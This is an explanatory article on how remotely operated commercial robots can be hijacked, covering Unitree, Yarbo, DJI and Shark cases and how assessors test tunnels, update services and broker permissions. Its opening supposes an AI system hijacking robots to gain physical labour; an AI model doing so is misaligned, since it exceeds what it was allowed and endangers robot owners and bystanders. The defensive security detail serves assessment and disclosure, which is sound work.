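# Remote-access backdoors and the hijacking of remotely operated commercial robots

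## How robots are driven from a distance, and who can reach them

Many commercial robots, from vacuum cleaners to four-legged inspection machines and humanoids, take instructions through a communication link. Controlling a robot through such a link is called teleoperation, whether the operator is a person or a program. Owners use it to steer a machine around a plant, look through its cameras or free it when it gets stuck. The same link can also let other people hijack the robot, which means taking control of it without the owner's consent. Since the operator can be a program, an AI system that could hijack robots might gain physical labour without hiring anybody.

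Security researchers have studied attacks on remotely operated robots for over a decade. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, dates the first experimental attacks on a teleoperated surgical robot to 2015, when Bonaci and colleagues took over its controls. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa, of the security firm IOActive, described exploitable flaws in many commercial robots. Since then, phones have become an ordinary part of how robots are controlled. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*, examined 507 Android apps for robots and similar devices. Such apps set up the robot, log the user in, generate commands and help deliver software updates.

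### The paths a command can take

To make a robot walk forward at half a metre per second, an operator with a handheld controller pushes a stick. The handset converts the stick's position into a speed and sends it to the robot by radio. A motion program on board works out where the legs should go and passes targets to the motor controllers, which set the current in each motor. MYBOTSHOP's *GO2 User Manual* gives a remote-control distance of more than 30 metres for the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree, so an intruder using this radio link has to be nearby. The intruder would also gain less by imitating the handset than by imitating the phone app. According to the University of Melbourne's *operation setup* notes for the same robot, the handset offers only manual driving, while the app adds waypoints and direct access to an arm.

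A phone can reach a robot by Bluetooth or local Wi-Fi, often for different purposes. According to Unitree's *System architecture diagram* for its G1 humanoid, Bluetooth handles network configuration and security verification. A phone uses this short-range radio service, the Bluetooth setup interface, to give a new robot its Wi-Fi details. Steering then goes over Wi-Fi. Simpler machines may take motor commands over Bluetooth itself. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a security assessment of consumer robots, covers one of these, the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. The testers ran 16 different commands on it, including motor control, and the robot never checked who was sending them. The datasheet range of its radio module is about 70 metres, enough to reach it from the street or a neighbouring flat.

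Li and colleagues give two engineering reasons why local control is hard to protect. First, a drone in a field has no internet connection for verifying certificates, so developers embed a fixed key in the app, where anyone who unpacks the app can read it. If every robot of a model accepts the same key, that person can use it on all of them. Second, live video and steering need low delay, and some developers drop encryption to save time. The study found 12,975 suspect patterns in code, about a fifth of them false alarms by the team's own check. This count indicates how common the shortcuts are, but it does not measure how many robots a stranger could steer.

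Over longer distances, commands usually go through the maker's cloud. Weston Robot's *Go2 Robot Dog* guide lists two long-range modes for the Go2. Either the phone and robot are on separate Wi-Fi networks and a paid service transfers data between them, or the robot has a SIM card. On the G1, Unitree divides the cloud's work between several servers. A web service records which user is linked to which robot. Another is a message broker, a cloud server that passes status reports and commands between robots and apps, often over the MQTT protocol. It handles fault reports, software upgrades and the messages that the phone and robot exchange to set up a live session. The session uses WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers, to carry pictures, sound, laser-scanner data and steering commands. It runs directly between phone and robot if their networks allow it; otherwise a relay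 server forwards the data.

So a command to walk doesn't have to pass through the G1's broker. Other designs do send commands through a broker. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) describes one such design, a teleoperated arm for finishing 3D-printed parts. Anyone with the right to publish on the broker's command channel can move the arm. On the G1, an intruder in the broker would still have to set up a live session or misuse the upgrade service.

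A remote tunnel is a connection that the robot opens to an outside server, through which others can reach the robot. The robot opens the connection because home routers and company firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. Commands sent through the tunnel, such as an order to walk, appear to come from a device on the robot's own network. Interfaces that the designers left unguarded because they assumed only the household could reach them become reachable from anywhere. Unitree's older Go1 robot dog had a tunnel of this kind. An outgoing connection is not suspicious by itself. The finishing arm also connects outward to its broker and accepts no incoming connections, which makes it harder to attack. The risk depends on what the server is allowed to request and who can get into it.

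The over-the-air update service, through which a maker sends new software to robots, can change what every later command does, even though it carries no steering commands itself. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged Spot, signs its software with a key that only the company controls. According to its *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), the robot verifies the signature before installing an update and checks programs again before running them. A stranger who intercepts the download therefore cannot substitute a different program, but the maker could, as could anyone who obtained the signing key. The HOBOT window cleaner accepted new firmware, the software built into the device, without checking the sender or a signature.

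### What stays on board

None of these paths has to carry the commands that keep a robot upright. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe control in layers, with roughly 200 to 1,000 corrections a second at the motors, 50 to 200 for walking, and fewer than 30 for planning and navigation. The fast layers normally run on the robot itself. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart, monitored its software, and found that the main motion program alone used about one and a half processor cores.

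The operator supplies little by comparison. In Unitree's *High-level motion service interface*, the G1's ordinary move command contains three numbers, for forward, sideways and turning speed. Controlling the hands adds little more. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), a G1's operator sets a target for each hand and a walking speed, and the software moves the legs, waist and arms to match. Even when the robot copies a person's whole body, its own computer can keep it balanced. The system in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) sends reference movements over Wi-Fi 50 times a second, while the robot's computer runs the control program and a lower-level 500-hertz loop.

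This is why a driver can be far away. Sabouri treats delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for handheld driving, but also warns that a 50-millisecond delay can make a quadruped miss a step on stairs and fall. The warning doesn't seem to fit a robot that balances on board, since a late speed command leaves it walking at the old speed but does not delay its balancing. It fits better when an outside computer does the balancing. *Mind the Phase* (2026) ran Spot that way from a desktop computer, over a network cable with a total delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds.

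Robots respond differently when the link drops. A G1 stops about a second after its last move command unless someone has switched on continuous movement. Under Menlo's *Robot Control* specification, the Asimov humanoid keeps walking at the last commanded speed until a new command arrives. Cutting the connection would therefore stop a hijacked G1 in its default setting but leave a hijacked Asimov walking.

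### What a hijacker could make the robot do

At a minimum, an intruder can see and hear through the robot. On Spot, programs can read the cameras and the robot's condition without having control of its movements. Menlo's *Wire format* includes sound in both directions, so someone with full access to a live Asimov session could speak through the robot as well as listen.

A hijacker who can send ordinary commands has roughly the same control as an owner holding the remote. The robot keeps its balance and still applies the maker's speed limits; the G1 and the Asimov both reduce an excessive speed to the permitted range. The hijacker can still walk the robot out of a door or into somebody. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram machine moving at 3 metres per second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The hijacker may also be able to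 do useful work with a G1, because it lets a program move the arms while the built-in controller controls the legs.

Commanding individual joints bypasses the robot's balance program, so a hijacker without their own walking program would mostly just make the robot fall over. On Unitree's G1, joint control requires debug mode, because the built-in motion program starts at power-on and its commands would otherwise conflict with the operator's. In joint mode, an Asimov takes positions for all 25 joints about 50 times a second and goes limp if they stop for 200 milliseconds. The maker's walking-speed limits no longer apply at this level, though other limits may. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* requires a special licence and still limits joint positions and loads to what the robot can withstand. For complex movements, the company encourages developers to send 100 to 333 commands a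 second.

Root access is full control of a computer, including the right to replace its software. An intruder who has it can remove limits that exist only in software, shut out the owner's app, or install a controller on the robot itself to avoid the delay of a distant link. Root access can also persist after the intruder's original connection ends. How much of the robot the intruder can control depends on which computer they have reached. The education version of the G1 has two, one for Unitree's closed motion program and one for developers, and root access to the developer computer does not automatically give root access to the other. Spot checks programs before they run, which makes them harder to replace.

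### Backdoors, support channels and accidental flaws

The word "backdoor" is more useful when it means only a way into a device that the maker put there and did not disclose to the owner, though reports of hijackable robots often use it for any way in. The maker's motive doesn't matter, so a forgotten maintenance service would qualify as much as a spying tool. A support channel is a way in that the maker has disclosed. For example, Unitree openly describes the G1's cloud connection as a means of fault detection, remote operation and upgrades, and states that the robot connects "only after user authorization". An accidental flaw is a mistake in a function with a legitimate purpose, like the missing signature check on the window cleaner.

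Mayoral-Vilches found that a G1 stayed connected to outside servers and sent them data about its state and surroundings without explicit consent, which is hard to reconcile with Unitree's statement. Sending data out breaches privacy but does not by itself give outsiders access to the robot. However, the robot's update service held one of those connections, and an update service can install software. Checking disclosure therefore requires examining the robot's network traffic as well as reading the manual. Even a fully disclosed support channel can still have a flaw that lets strangers in.

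Whether remote access comes from a flaw, a support channel or a backdoor affects the remedy more than the danger. A maker can correct a flaw, and an owner may be able to switch off a support channel. An owner who finds a backdoor also has reason to check whether the maker left other features undocumented.

Researchers and makers record all of these as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of disclosed security flaws. Each entry usually has a severity score, the CVSS, from 0 to 10. The score rises with how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow; 7 and above counts as high, 9 and above as critical. It does not measure intent, the number of robots affected or the likelihood of an attack. Sabouri lists three entries from 2025 for the Vision 60, a robot dog that the American company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. An unprotected control channel scored 9.2,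 open sockets on the robot's body 8.7, and passwords left in the control app 7.0. Ranking the risk of remote hijacking by these scores would put the sockets above the passwords, although an attacker would have to plug a cable into the robot to use the sockets.

A lack of recorded flaws can also mislead. Sabouri found no CVE for ANYmal, a Swiss inspection robot, but also no published independent audit, so the absence may only mean that no outsider has looked. For hijacking, the number that matters is how many robots are exposed, meaning that a stranger could hijack them through a flaw that is present and reachable on a given date. A robot is no longer counted once its owner installs the fix, but the CVE entry stays in the catalogue.

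### Authentication and authorisation

Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, own the same model of robot vacuum cleaner. When Ben logs in to the maker's app with his password, the server confirms who he is, which is called authentication. Ben then sends a start command with the serial number of Anna's robot. The server must now check whether Ben may control that robot, which is called authorisation. If it skips this check, Ben can control Anna's robot from his own account, and a stronger password on her side will not help.

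The broker for the finishing arm performs both checks by requiring every user to log in and accepting commands only from operator accounts. That rule is sufficient for one arm in one laboratory, but a maker with a hundred thousand customers also needs to limit each customer to their own robots, because every customer is a legitimate operator.

According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a program that has authenticated with Spot must still acquire a lease, keep a software stop active and switch on the motors before it can move the robot. Only one program at a time can hold the lease for a given part of the robot, and the robot rejects commands from the rest, according to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*. However, another program can take the lease by force. The lease prevents two legitimate operators from interfering with each other by accident, but offers little protection against an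 intruder who has an operator's login.

### What an assessor asks, in order

Depending on the robot and its owner's settings, it may be reachable by people within Bluetooth range, people on the same Wi-Fi, everyone with an account with the manufacturer, or anyone on the internet. According to Boston Dynamics' *Concepts* page, Spot's controlling program can run on a tablet beside the robot or in a distant cloud, and can connect over any ordinary computer network.

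The assessor next looks for the controls that stop those people on each path: authentication, authorisation and, for updates, a signature. The assessor tests these controls on a robot they own, because a login screen in the app doesn't show what the robot will accept from other sources.

Missing checks differ in what they could let an intruder make the robot do. A leaked camera picture and root access are both security failures, but only root access could let the intruder use the robot for their own purposes.

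An owner whose commands still get through can stop a hijacked G1 by switching it to damping mode, which the robot always accepts and which ends active balancing. An owner whom the hijacker has locked out needs an emergency stop that works without the network, or has to wait for the battery to run down.

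## Checking for remote access built in by the maker

An assessor should start with access that the maker installed, because it can bypass every other protection on the robot. A strong app password does little if the robot also keeps open a remote tunnel that accepts a different key. The owner's settings may not show such access, so the assessor has to look for it in the robot's network traffic and files.

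### How to find a hidden channel

The assessor connects the robot to a router that records traffic, switches it on without opening the app, and notes which outside servers it contacts, how soon, and how much data goes each way. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their destination or size. On Unitree's G1 humanoid, Mayoral-Vilches recorded two connections to outside servers within five seconds of start-up. To read the messages, he needed access to the robot's computer, where he copied the data just before the software encrypted it.

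With that access, an assessor can also list background programs and see which start automatically. The list can reveal a channel that sent no traffic during the network test, perhaps because a setting was off. It also helps with robots that have their own SIM card, since their traffic never passes through the assessor's router.

The assessor next resets the robot to factory settings, updates its software and repeats the same tests. If the owner deletes a remote-access program and it comes back, the owner cannot close the channel alone. The assessor then compares the findings with the manual, the privacy policy and the app's consent screens to distinguish a disclosed support channel from a backdoor. A clean result applies only to the software version tested, because the next over-the-air update could add a channel.

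### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

Unitree's Go1 robot dog would have failed this check the first time it was switched on. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a remote tunnel while experimenting with their own Go1s, and published a report in March 2025. Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group that can assign CVE numbers, then entered the flaw in the public catalogue. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the robot started a program called CloudSail every time it booted. CloudSail is a commercial service that companies use legitimately to manage equipment behind routers and firewalls, but Unitree did not mention it in any documentation supplied with the Go1 and did not let owners accept or refuse it.

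Every version of the robot, from the $2,500 basic model to the $8,500 education model, had the same tunnel service, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*.

Makris and Finisterre obtained a working management key. This single key covered the whole fleet, so they could list the robots on the service and open a tunnel to any that were online. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, they could then reach a robot's web interface and live camera without logging in. The web interface had no authentication of its own, and the tunnel made it reachable from outside the owner's network.

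For deeper access, an intruder needed to log in to the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that handles part of the robot's control. Unitree shipped it with a widely known default username and password. Anyone who reached a robot with the login unchanged could take full control of it and use it to attack other devices on the owner's network. But according to heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*, some of the robot's own scripts rely on the default password and stop working properly if the owner changes it.

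According to SecurityWeek, Makris and Finisterre found that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were active when they looked. The larger number indicates how many robots the key could have given access to over the years, though not all at once. Only the two active robots were exposed at that moment, but any other Go1 with the tunnel still enabled could have become exposed as soon as its owner switched it on with an internet connection.

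The records also pointed to robots at American research universities. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* names MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon as places whose robots could have been vulnerable at some point. This is not evidence that anyone broke into these robots. Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw by testing it on each other's robots.

On 2 December 2023, a researcher publicly warned Unitree on Twitter about a suspected backdoor. Unitree withdrew the key on 23 March 2025, more than 15 months after the warning and two days after Makris and Finisterre published their findings. The withdrawal protected every Go1 at once, including robots whose owners had never heard of the problem. However, the tunnel program remained on the robots and would work again with a new key, so AHA! advised owners to disable it. Makris and Finisterre went further and recommended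 that owners take the robot off the network permanently and check their logs for signs of a break-in.

The severity score for this flaw understates its importance. AHA! gave it a provisional 6.1, but the factors in its own entry produce 6.6 under the standard formula, which is the score heise reports. Both are in the medium range. The score is fairly low because the formula treats the management key as a high privilege that an attacker must already have, even though one leaked key gives access to every robot.

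Unitree replied that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" and used it to change data and programs on users' machines with high-level permission. Even if the company is right about how the researchers got the key, its statement supports their main technical finding, that one key was enough to change the software on customers' robots. The statement doesn't explain why the tunnel was left out of the manual.

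The company also told Axios that newer models, including the Go2 and its humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected. Mayoral-Vilches's list of the G1's start-up services does not include CloudSail, which gives some independent support to the claim for that model. This evidence covers only the CloudSail tunnel, and the G1 had separate flaws in its Bluetooth setup interface.

### The Yarbo yard robot

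Unitree said remote tunnels were common in robots on the market. A year later, Makris found one in a much more dangerous machine, a yard robot sold for about $5,000 by Yarbo, a brand of the Shenzhen company Hanyang Tech. The robot weighs around 200 pounds (90 kilograms), drives on tracks, and can mow grass or clear snow with different attachments.

Makris examined the Android app in March 2026 and the robot's files in April. He found a login service that gave root access and a tunnel that made the service reachable from the internet. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), owners could not switch the service off in the settings, and it survived both factory resets and ordinary updates. The robot restored the service during normal start-up, so an assessor who deleted it would have seen it return after a restart.

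Every Yarbo had the same root password. Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) explains that the password was readable in one of the robot's software components, so Makris did not have to guess it. An owner could change the password, but the next update restored the original. To reach a particular robot, an attacker needed only the shared password and the robot's serial number, which followed a predictable pattern.

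The company's message broker made it easier to choose a target because it did not separate one robot's messages from another's. Anyone with access to one robot's messages could read those from the whole fleet, including the robots' locations. Makris could also retrieve owners' email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords. The broker flaw and the shared password each have their own CVE entry, but the three weaknesses together were far worse than any one of them. The tunnel would have been much less useful to a stranger if each robot had had its own password.

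*CVE-2026-7413 Detail* (2026), an entry in the national vulnerability database maintained by the American standards agency NIST, adds little independent evidence. It repeats AHA!'s description, and as of May 2026 NIST had not added its own score. A journalist's test, and later Yarbo, provided better confirmation.

Hollister (2026) described the test in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, written for the American technology news site The Verge. Makris first showed him a map of about 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe, and said he was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. Hollister visited two owners whose homes Makris had located. One confirmed that the email address and Wi-Fi passwords were his. The other, a retired network engineer, had put his robot on an isolated guest network, which would have limited an intruder's access to his other devices.

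With the engineer's permission, Makris then took control of his robot in California from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. He did this while it was idle and again while it was mowing, and could see Hollister through its cameras. Hollister lay down in its path. With the blades off, Makris drove the robot backwards until its tracks climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned him to the ground, then moved it off him.

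The test proved that a person on another continent could drive the robot into somebody. It involved only one robot, moving in reverse, which is too little to support Kaspersky's further conclusion that the robot has no built-in safety feature that reacts to an obstacle. Makris also did not start the blades with a person nearby.

He also said that a hacker could send a command to unlock the robot after someone had pressed its red emergency stop button. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) presents this as fact, but Hollister reported it only as Makris's statement and did not test it. If Makris is right, the motors can run again without anyone resetting the button by hand. That would endanger anyone near a hijacked mower, so the claim deserves a direct test with the blades removed.

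Yarbo's account of its remote access changed several times. When Makris contacted the company in April, customer support described the tunnel as a safe tool that only Yarbo's engineers used for diagnosing faults, and the company assured him that the robot remained under the owner's "exclusive control". Yarbo had no security contact, and Makris decided to publish on 7 May without waiting for a fix. Publishing early gave attackers a chance to use the information, but he thought Yarbo would not take the problem seriously without public pressure.

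Yarbo responded within a day. In a statement that Hollister published in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower that ran me over* (2026), co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed that the "core technical findings are accurate" and apologised. Yarbo had temporarily cut off remote access, and promised to give each robot its own credentials. It still planned to keep a tunnel for authorised staff, but they would need the user's permission, and Yarbo would gradually begin to log their sessions. Hollister pointed out that the company had already claimed, falsely, that only authorised employees had access.

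On 9 May, Yarbo's spokespeople still argued that removing remote diagnosis completely would make it harder to help customers with safety and connection problems. Two days later, Kohlmann told The Verge (2026) that remote access would become an optional component, which owners could install if they wanted help. This is a much stronger remedy than restricting who may use the tunnel, because a robot without the component has no tunnel for an intruder to enter, even with leaked passwords.

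Owners who had disconnected their Yarbo robots for safety had to reconnect them to receive the promised update. According to Kaspersky, Yarbo had released two updates by July, but it was still unclear whether they had fixed everything.

### The G1's reports to its maker

The Go1 and Yarbo tunnels let outsiders log in to the robots. The G1's background connections are less direct. One carries reports on the robot's condition to the maker, and another belongs to the update service. In a shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre argue that these connections make the humanoid a "trojan horse". That paper has the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*, as the assessment that covered the window cleaner.

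The team captured ten minutes of traffic in September 2025. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes. Each report contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, the position and temperature of its joints, the status of its programs, and the load on its processor and memory. A maintenance engineer would find all of this useful, but the maker could also use it to work out when the robot was in use and roughly what it was doing.

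The abstract of Mayoral-Vilches's full report includes sound and images in the data sent out, but the sample message he prints contains neither. The G1 is equipped for surveillance, with microphones that record continuously, a camera, and a software library for streaming video to the cloud. But *Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges that its limited inspection could not confirm that the robot was using them for this purpose.

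The traffic figures are also evidence against live video. Mayoral-Vilches counts 187,378 bytes sent to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second. Even small, low-quality video normally needs about a hundred times more. He also gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to that server, which would be enough for a modest video stream, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes in ten minutes. The higher rate therefore cannot be the average, and may be a brief peak or an estimate of the connection's speed.

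Two or three status reports account for at most 14,000 of those bytes. The rest could be routine connection traffic, but it is also enough for a few photographs or about a minute of compressed speech. The byte count also leaves out the G1's separate connection for voice chat. Recording the traffic on every connection for longer, with the app closed and people talking near the robot, would be a much better test.

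*How secure are robots?* (2026), an interview published by ZHAW, a Zurich university that owns a G1, presents a calmer view. Robotics expert Jorge Pena Queralta says the university keeps its robot off the internet, so the robot cannot send data to anyone. He compares robots to drones and phone apps that send data to their makers, and thinks the important question is whether companies disclose this. He accepts that data could leave a robot paired with a phone app, and that this could become a problem as companies sell more robots to consumers.

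His answer holds for the university's robot, and it doesn't contradict the measurements from a connected one. The two sides differ more over how practical it is to stay offline. Mayoral-Vilches warns that complete isolation severely limits what the robot can do. ZHAW loses little by staying offline, because its education version has a second computer that researchers can control fully, and they do not need the phone app. A customer who bought a G1 to operate from another city could not keep it offline.

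The update connection matters more for hijacking than the status reports do. It opens within seconds of start-up, reconnects automatically after an interruption, and can deliver commands as well as software. Whoever controls the update server therefore has ongoing access to the robot without needing new permission each time. The same is true of most devices that update themselves, including those from reputable makers.

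How far this power extends beyond Unitree depends on whether the robot verifies what it installs. Mayoral-Vilches lists unverified update packages as a weakness, but the entry comes from an AI agent's survey of possible attacks, which the team did not carry out. The servers rejected connections without credentials, and the team chose not to log in with the credentials it found stored on the robot. The weakness is plausible but less certain than the Go1 and Yarbo flaws, which researchers demonstrated on working robots.

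Unitree discloses the G1's cloud connection, so it is a support channel and not a backdoor. "Trojan horse" is too strong a description of what the team found. However, Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no consent step for users, and no way to opt out.

### Espionage or careless engineering

When a backdoor becomes public, people soon argue about the maker's motives. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the Go1 tunnel "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Makris told Axios that he and Finisterre could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had been sloppy.

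Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intentional". Somebody at Unitree must have decided to put CloudSail on the Go1, and Yarbo has acknowledged building its tunnel for remote diagnosis. Neither fact shows that either company meant to spy on its customers. A maker may install remote access deliberately, leave it out of the manual through carelessness, and use it only for repairs.

Much of the evidence fits either explanation. On the Go1, Makris and Finisterre found remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished page for charging customers for the service. These suggest that Unitree planned to sell remote access and never finished the product. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also asked whether the payment page was an excuse prepared in case somebody noticed the tunnel, and why robots all over the world enrolled automatically if the service was meant only for China.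 The worldwide enrollment would also happen by accident if a company used one software image for every market. The tunnel program ran under its ordinary product name, which is odd if somebody was trying to hide it, but most owners would never have looked.

Programs that resist deletion are just as hard to interpret. Yarbo said its robots restored missing files to protect important services from accidental damage. On the G1, a supervising program restarts the reporting service if somebody stops it, and encryption prevents owners from changing the server address. Mayoral-Vilches suspects that Unitree designed these features to stop owners from interfering. But the same supervising program also manages the robot's walking software, and a company might encrypt its settings to hide them from competitors. Mayoral-Vilches rates the G1's security B+ overall and considers it probably the most elaborate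 he has seen in a commercial robot, partly because of the encryption.

Records of how people used the channel would be more informative. Connection logs might show employees opening cameras at universities or military sites when nobody had asked for support. Recorded network traffic might include sound or pictures sent by a robot that nobody was using. Code that switched on only for certain customers or places would be hard to explain as maintenance, and internal messages could establish why engineers built the channel. None of the published work on these three robots contains such evidence. That isn't strong evidence of innocence, because the companies hold most of the logs and outsiders have not seen them. The delay over the Go1 doesn't settle the matter either. A company might ignore a public warning for 15 months because it wanted to keep a spying tool, or because it had assigned nobody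 to read security reports.

The owner is exposed in either case, because the robot checks only whether a user has the right key or password. A support engineer, a dishonest employee, a thief, or a government that compelled the maker to hand over the credential could all get in. The Go1 affair is an example, if Unitree is right that outsiders took a key meant for management. A careless design may expose the owner to more people than a competent spying operation would, because a spy has reason to keep everyone else out.

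An assessor can therefore judge the risk of hijacking without knowing what the maker intended. The risk depends on which credential opens the channel, who could obtain it, how many robots it works on, and whether the owner can remove the channel for good. Intent matters again when the maker offers a repair, because the update that removes a backdoor comes from the company that installed it. An owner who suspects that company of spying has to repeat the tests after every update or keep the robot offline.

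## Checking whether the cloud keeps each account to its own robot

Even if a robot has no hidden tunnel, strangers may be able to control it through the cloud service its owner uses. If that service lets any customer command any robot, an intruder needs only an ordinary account or a login copied from a robot of their own. The assessor must therefore check what requests the maker's servers accept from a customer who has logged in correctly.

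### How a broker separates one robot from another

A message broker sorts messages into topics, which are labels that work like addresses. When a program publishes a message to a topic, the broker forwards it to every program subscribed to that topic. The phone and the robot each connect only to the broker, so the broker is usually the only place to check whether a command comes from the owner or a stranger.

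Anna and Ben, the neighbours with the same model of vacuum cleaner, need four topics between them. Each robot publishes its position and battery level to a status topic and reads its orders from a command topic. The robots also have their own logins, separate from the ones in the owners' apps. A safe broker would apply these permissions:

| Topic | Anna's app | Anna's robot | Ben's app | Ben's robot |
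|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's robot, status | read | publish | none | none |
| Anna's robot, commands | publish | read | none | none |
| Ben's robot, status | none | none | read | publish |
| Ben's robot, commands | none | none | publish | read |

Suppose the maker leaves out the rule that produces the "none" entries, so the broker accepts any request from anyone who has logged in. Both apps still work normally, and a tester with only one robot would not notice the problem. But Ben can now read the status of Anna's robot and publish to its command topic. He doesn't need to know its serial number in advance, because MQTT lets a program subscribe with a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics at once. The messages he receives usually contain the serial numbers he needs to address commands. In a fleet of 100,000 robots, his login would give him the same access to all 99,999 robots that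 aren't his.

Reading and publishing are separate permissions, so a maker can restrict one correctly but not the other. If Ben can only read, he can spy on Anna's home but can't hijack her robot. If he can only publish, he has to guess a robot's serial number to hijack it.

Encryption doesn't fix this, because it protects a message between the robot and the server, but the broker delivers the message in readable form to anyone it accepts as a subscriber (DroneXL, 2026). The separate credentials that Yarbo promised would not have been enough by themselves either. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, even a personal login to Yarbo's broker could command every robot in the fleet. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1, or 8.6 under the newer version of the scoring formula.

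To test for the gap, an assessor needs two robots, each registered to a different account. The assessor logs in to the first account and tries to read the second robot's status, then to send it a harmless command, such as an order to return to its dock. The service should refuse both requests. The assessor repeats the test with the login stored on the first robot, because the maker may have restricted access for the apps but not for the robots. A wildcard subscription would be quicker, but if the gap exists, it would also deliver data from strangers' homes.

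### The DJI Romo

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, discovered by accident that DJI's servers did not limit him to his own robot. He wanted to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker, with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to work out how the robot exchanged messages with DJI's servers, then built a control app that logged in with his robot's access token. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, about 7,000 robots responded to it.

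On 10 February 2026 he showed Hollister, the journalist who later took part in the Yarbo test, what he could access. In nine minutes his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. The messages included serial numbers, the rooms robots were cleaning, how far they had travelled and what obstacles they had met. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and brought the total to more than 10,000 devices.

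Hollister then gave Azdoufal the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing in another country. Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80 percent of its battery left, and he retrieved a floor plan that showed the correct shape and size of each room. This test is the best evidence in the case, because The Verge chose the robot and could compare the result with the owner's map.

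The evidence that Azdoufal could command the robots is weaker. He told The Verge that he could drive them and look and listen through them, and that he had tried this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked that kind of access, so Hollister could not see him drive the colleague's robot. The Popular Science headline *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* therefore goes further than the test. Azdoufal showed that he could read messages from thousands of robots, but reported commanding very few. It is still reasonable to think that he could have commanded many more, since a broker that doesn't check ownership would treat a friend's robot and a stranger's alike.

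He also opened his own Romo's camera without entering its security PIN. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive, used a limited version of the app to watch through his own robot's camera before he had paired the robot with his phone.

DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week. About half an hour later, thousands of robots appeared on Azdoufal's screen during the demonstration. The company later said that it had found a "backend permission validation issue" itself in late January and installed a first patch on 8 February, but had missed some of its servers. A second patch, on 10 February, covered the rest. By the next morning Azdoufal could no longer reach any robot, including his own. He doubts that DJI found the flaw before he did, and nobody outside the company has the records to settle the question.

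DJI's accounts of possible misuse differ slightly. In a statement to The Verge, the company linked nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, doesn't mention those exceptions and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The post also lists three security certifications for the Romo but doesn't specify whether any of them involved testing one customer's access to another's robot.

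The February patches stopped one account from reaching another account's robot but left other flaws open. According to *DJI rewards a researcher with $30,000 for Romo vulnerability discoveries*, DJI fixed the PIN problem by late February and expected to take about another month to fix a more serious flaw, which The Verge had agreed not to describe.

### The Shark certificate

A Shark vacuum had the same kind of gap, with worse consequences. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought one, took it apart and copied its certificate, the digital ID it uses to log in to the cloud. This required physical access to only one robot, which anyone can buy in a shop. SharkNinja, the American maker, uses a broker run by Amazon Web Services. The broker accepted the copied certificate for messages to and from other Shark vacuums in the same region (a cluster of Amazon data centres).

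In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), penetration tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The certificate correctly identified a genuine Shark vacuum, but the service did not limit that vacuum to its own messages.

A message to a Shark vacuum could also give its operating system commands, which ran with root access. The commands went in one field of the settings record that Amazon's service keeps in the cloud for each robot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 used the certificate from his first vacuum to take over a second, of a different model, watch live video from its camera and control its movement. The vacuums he tested stored home maps and kept the owner's Wi-Fi password in readable form.

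Shuttleworth points out that each weakness might have looked minor on its own. Someone who tested only the vacuum would have found that its owner could extract its certificate, which sounds harmless, while someone who tested only the cloud might have assumed that certificates never leave the robots.

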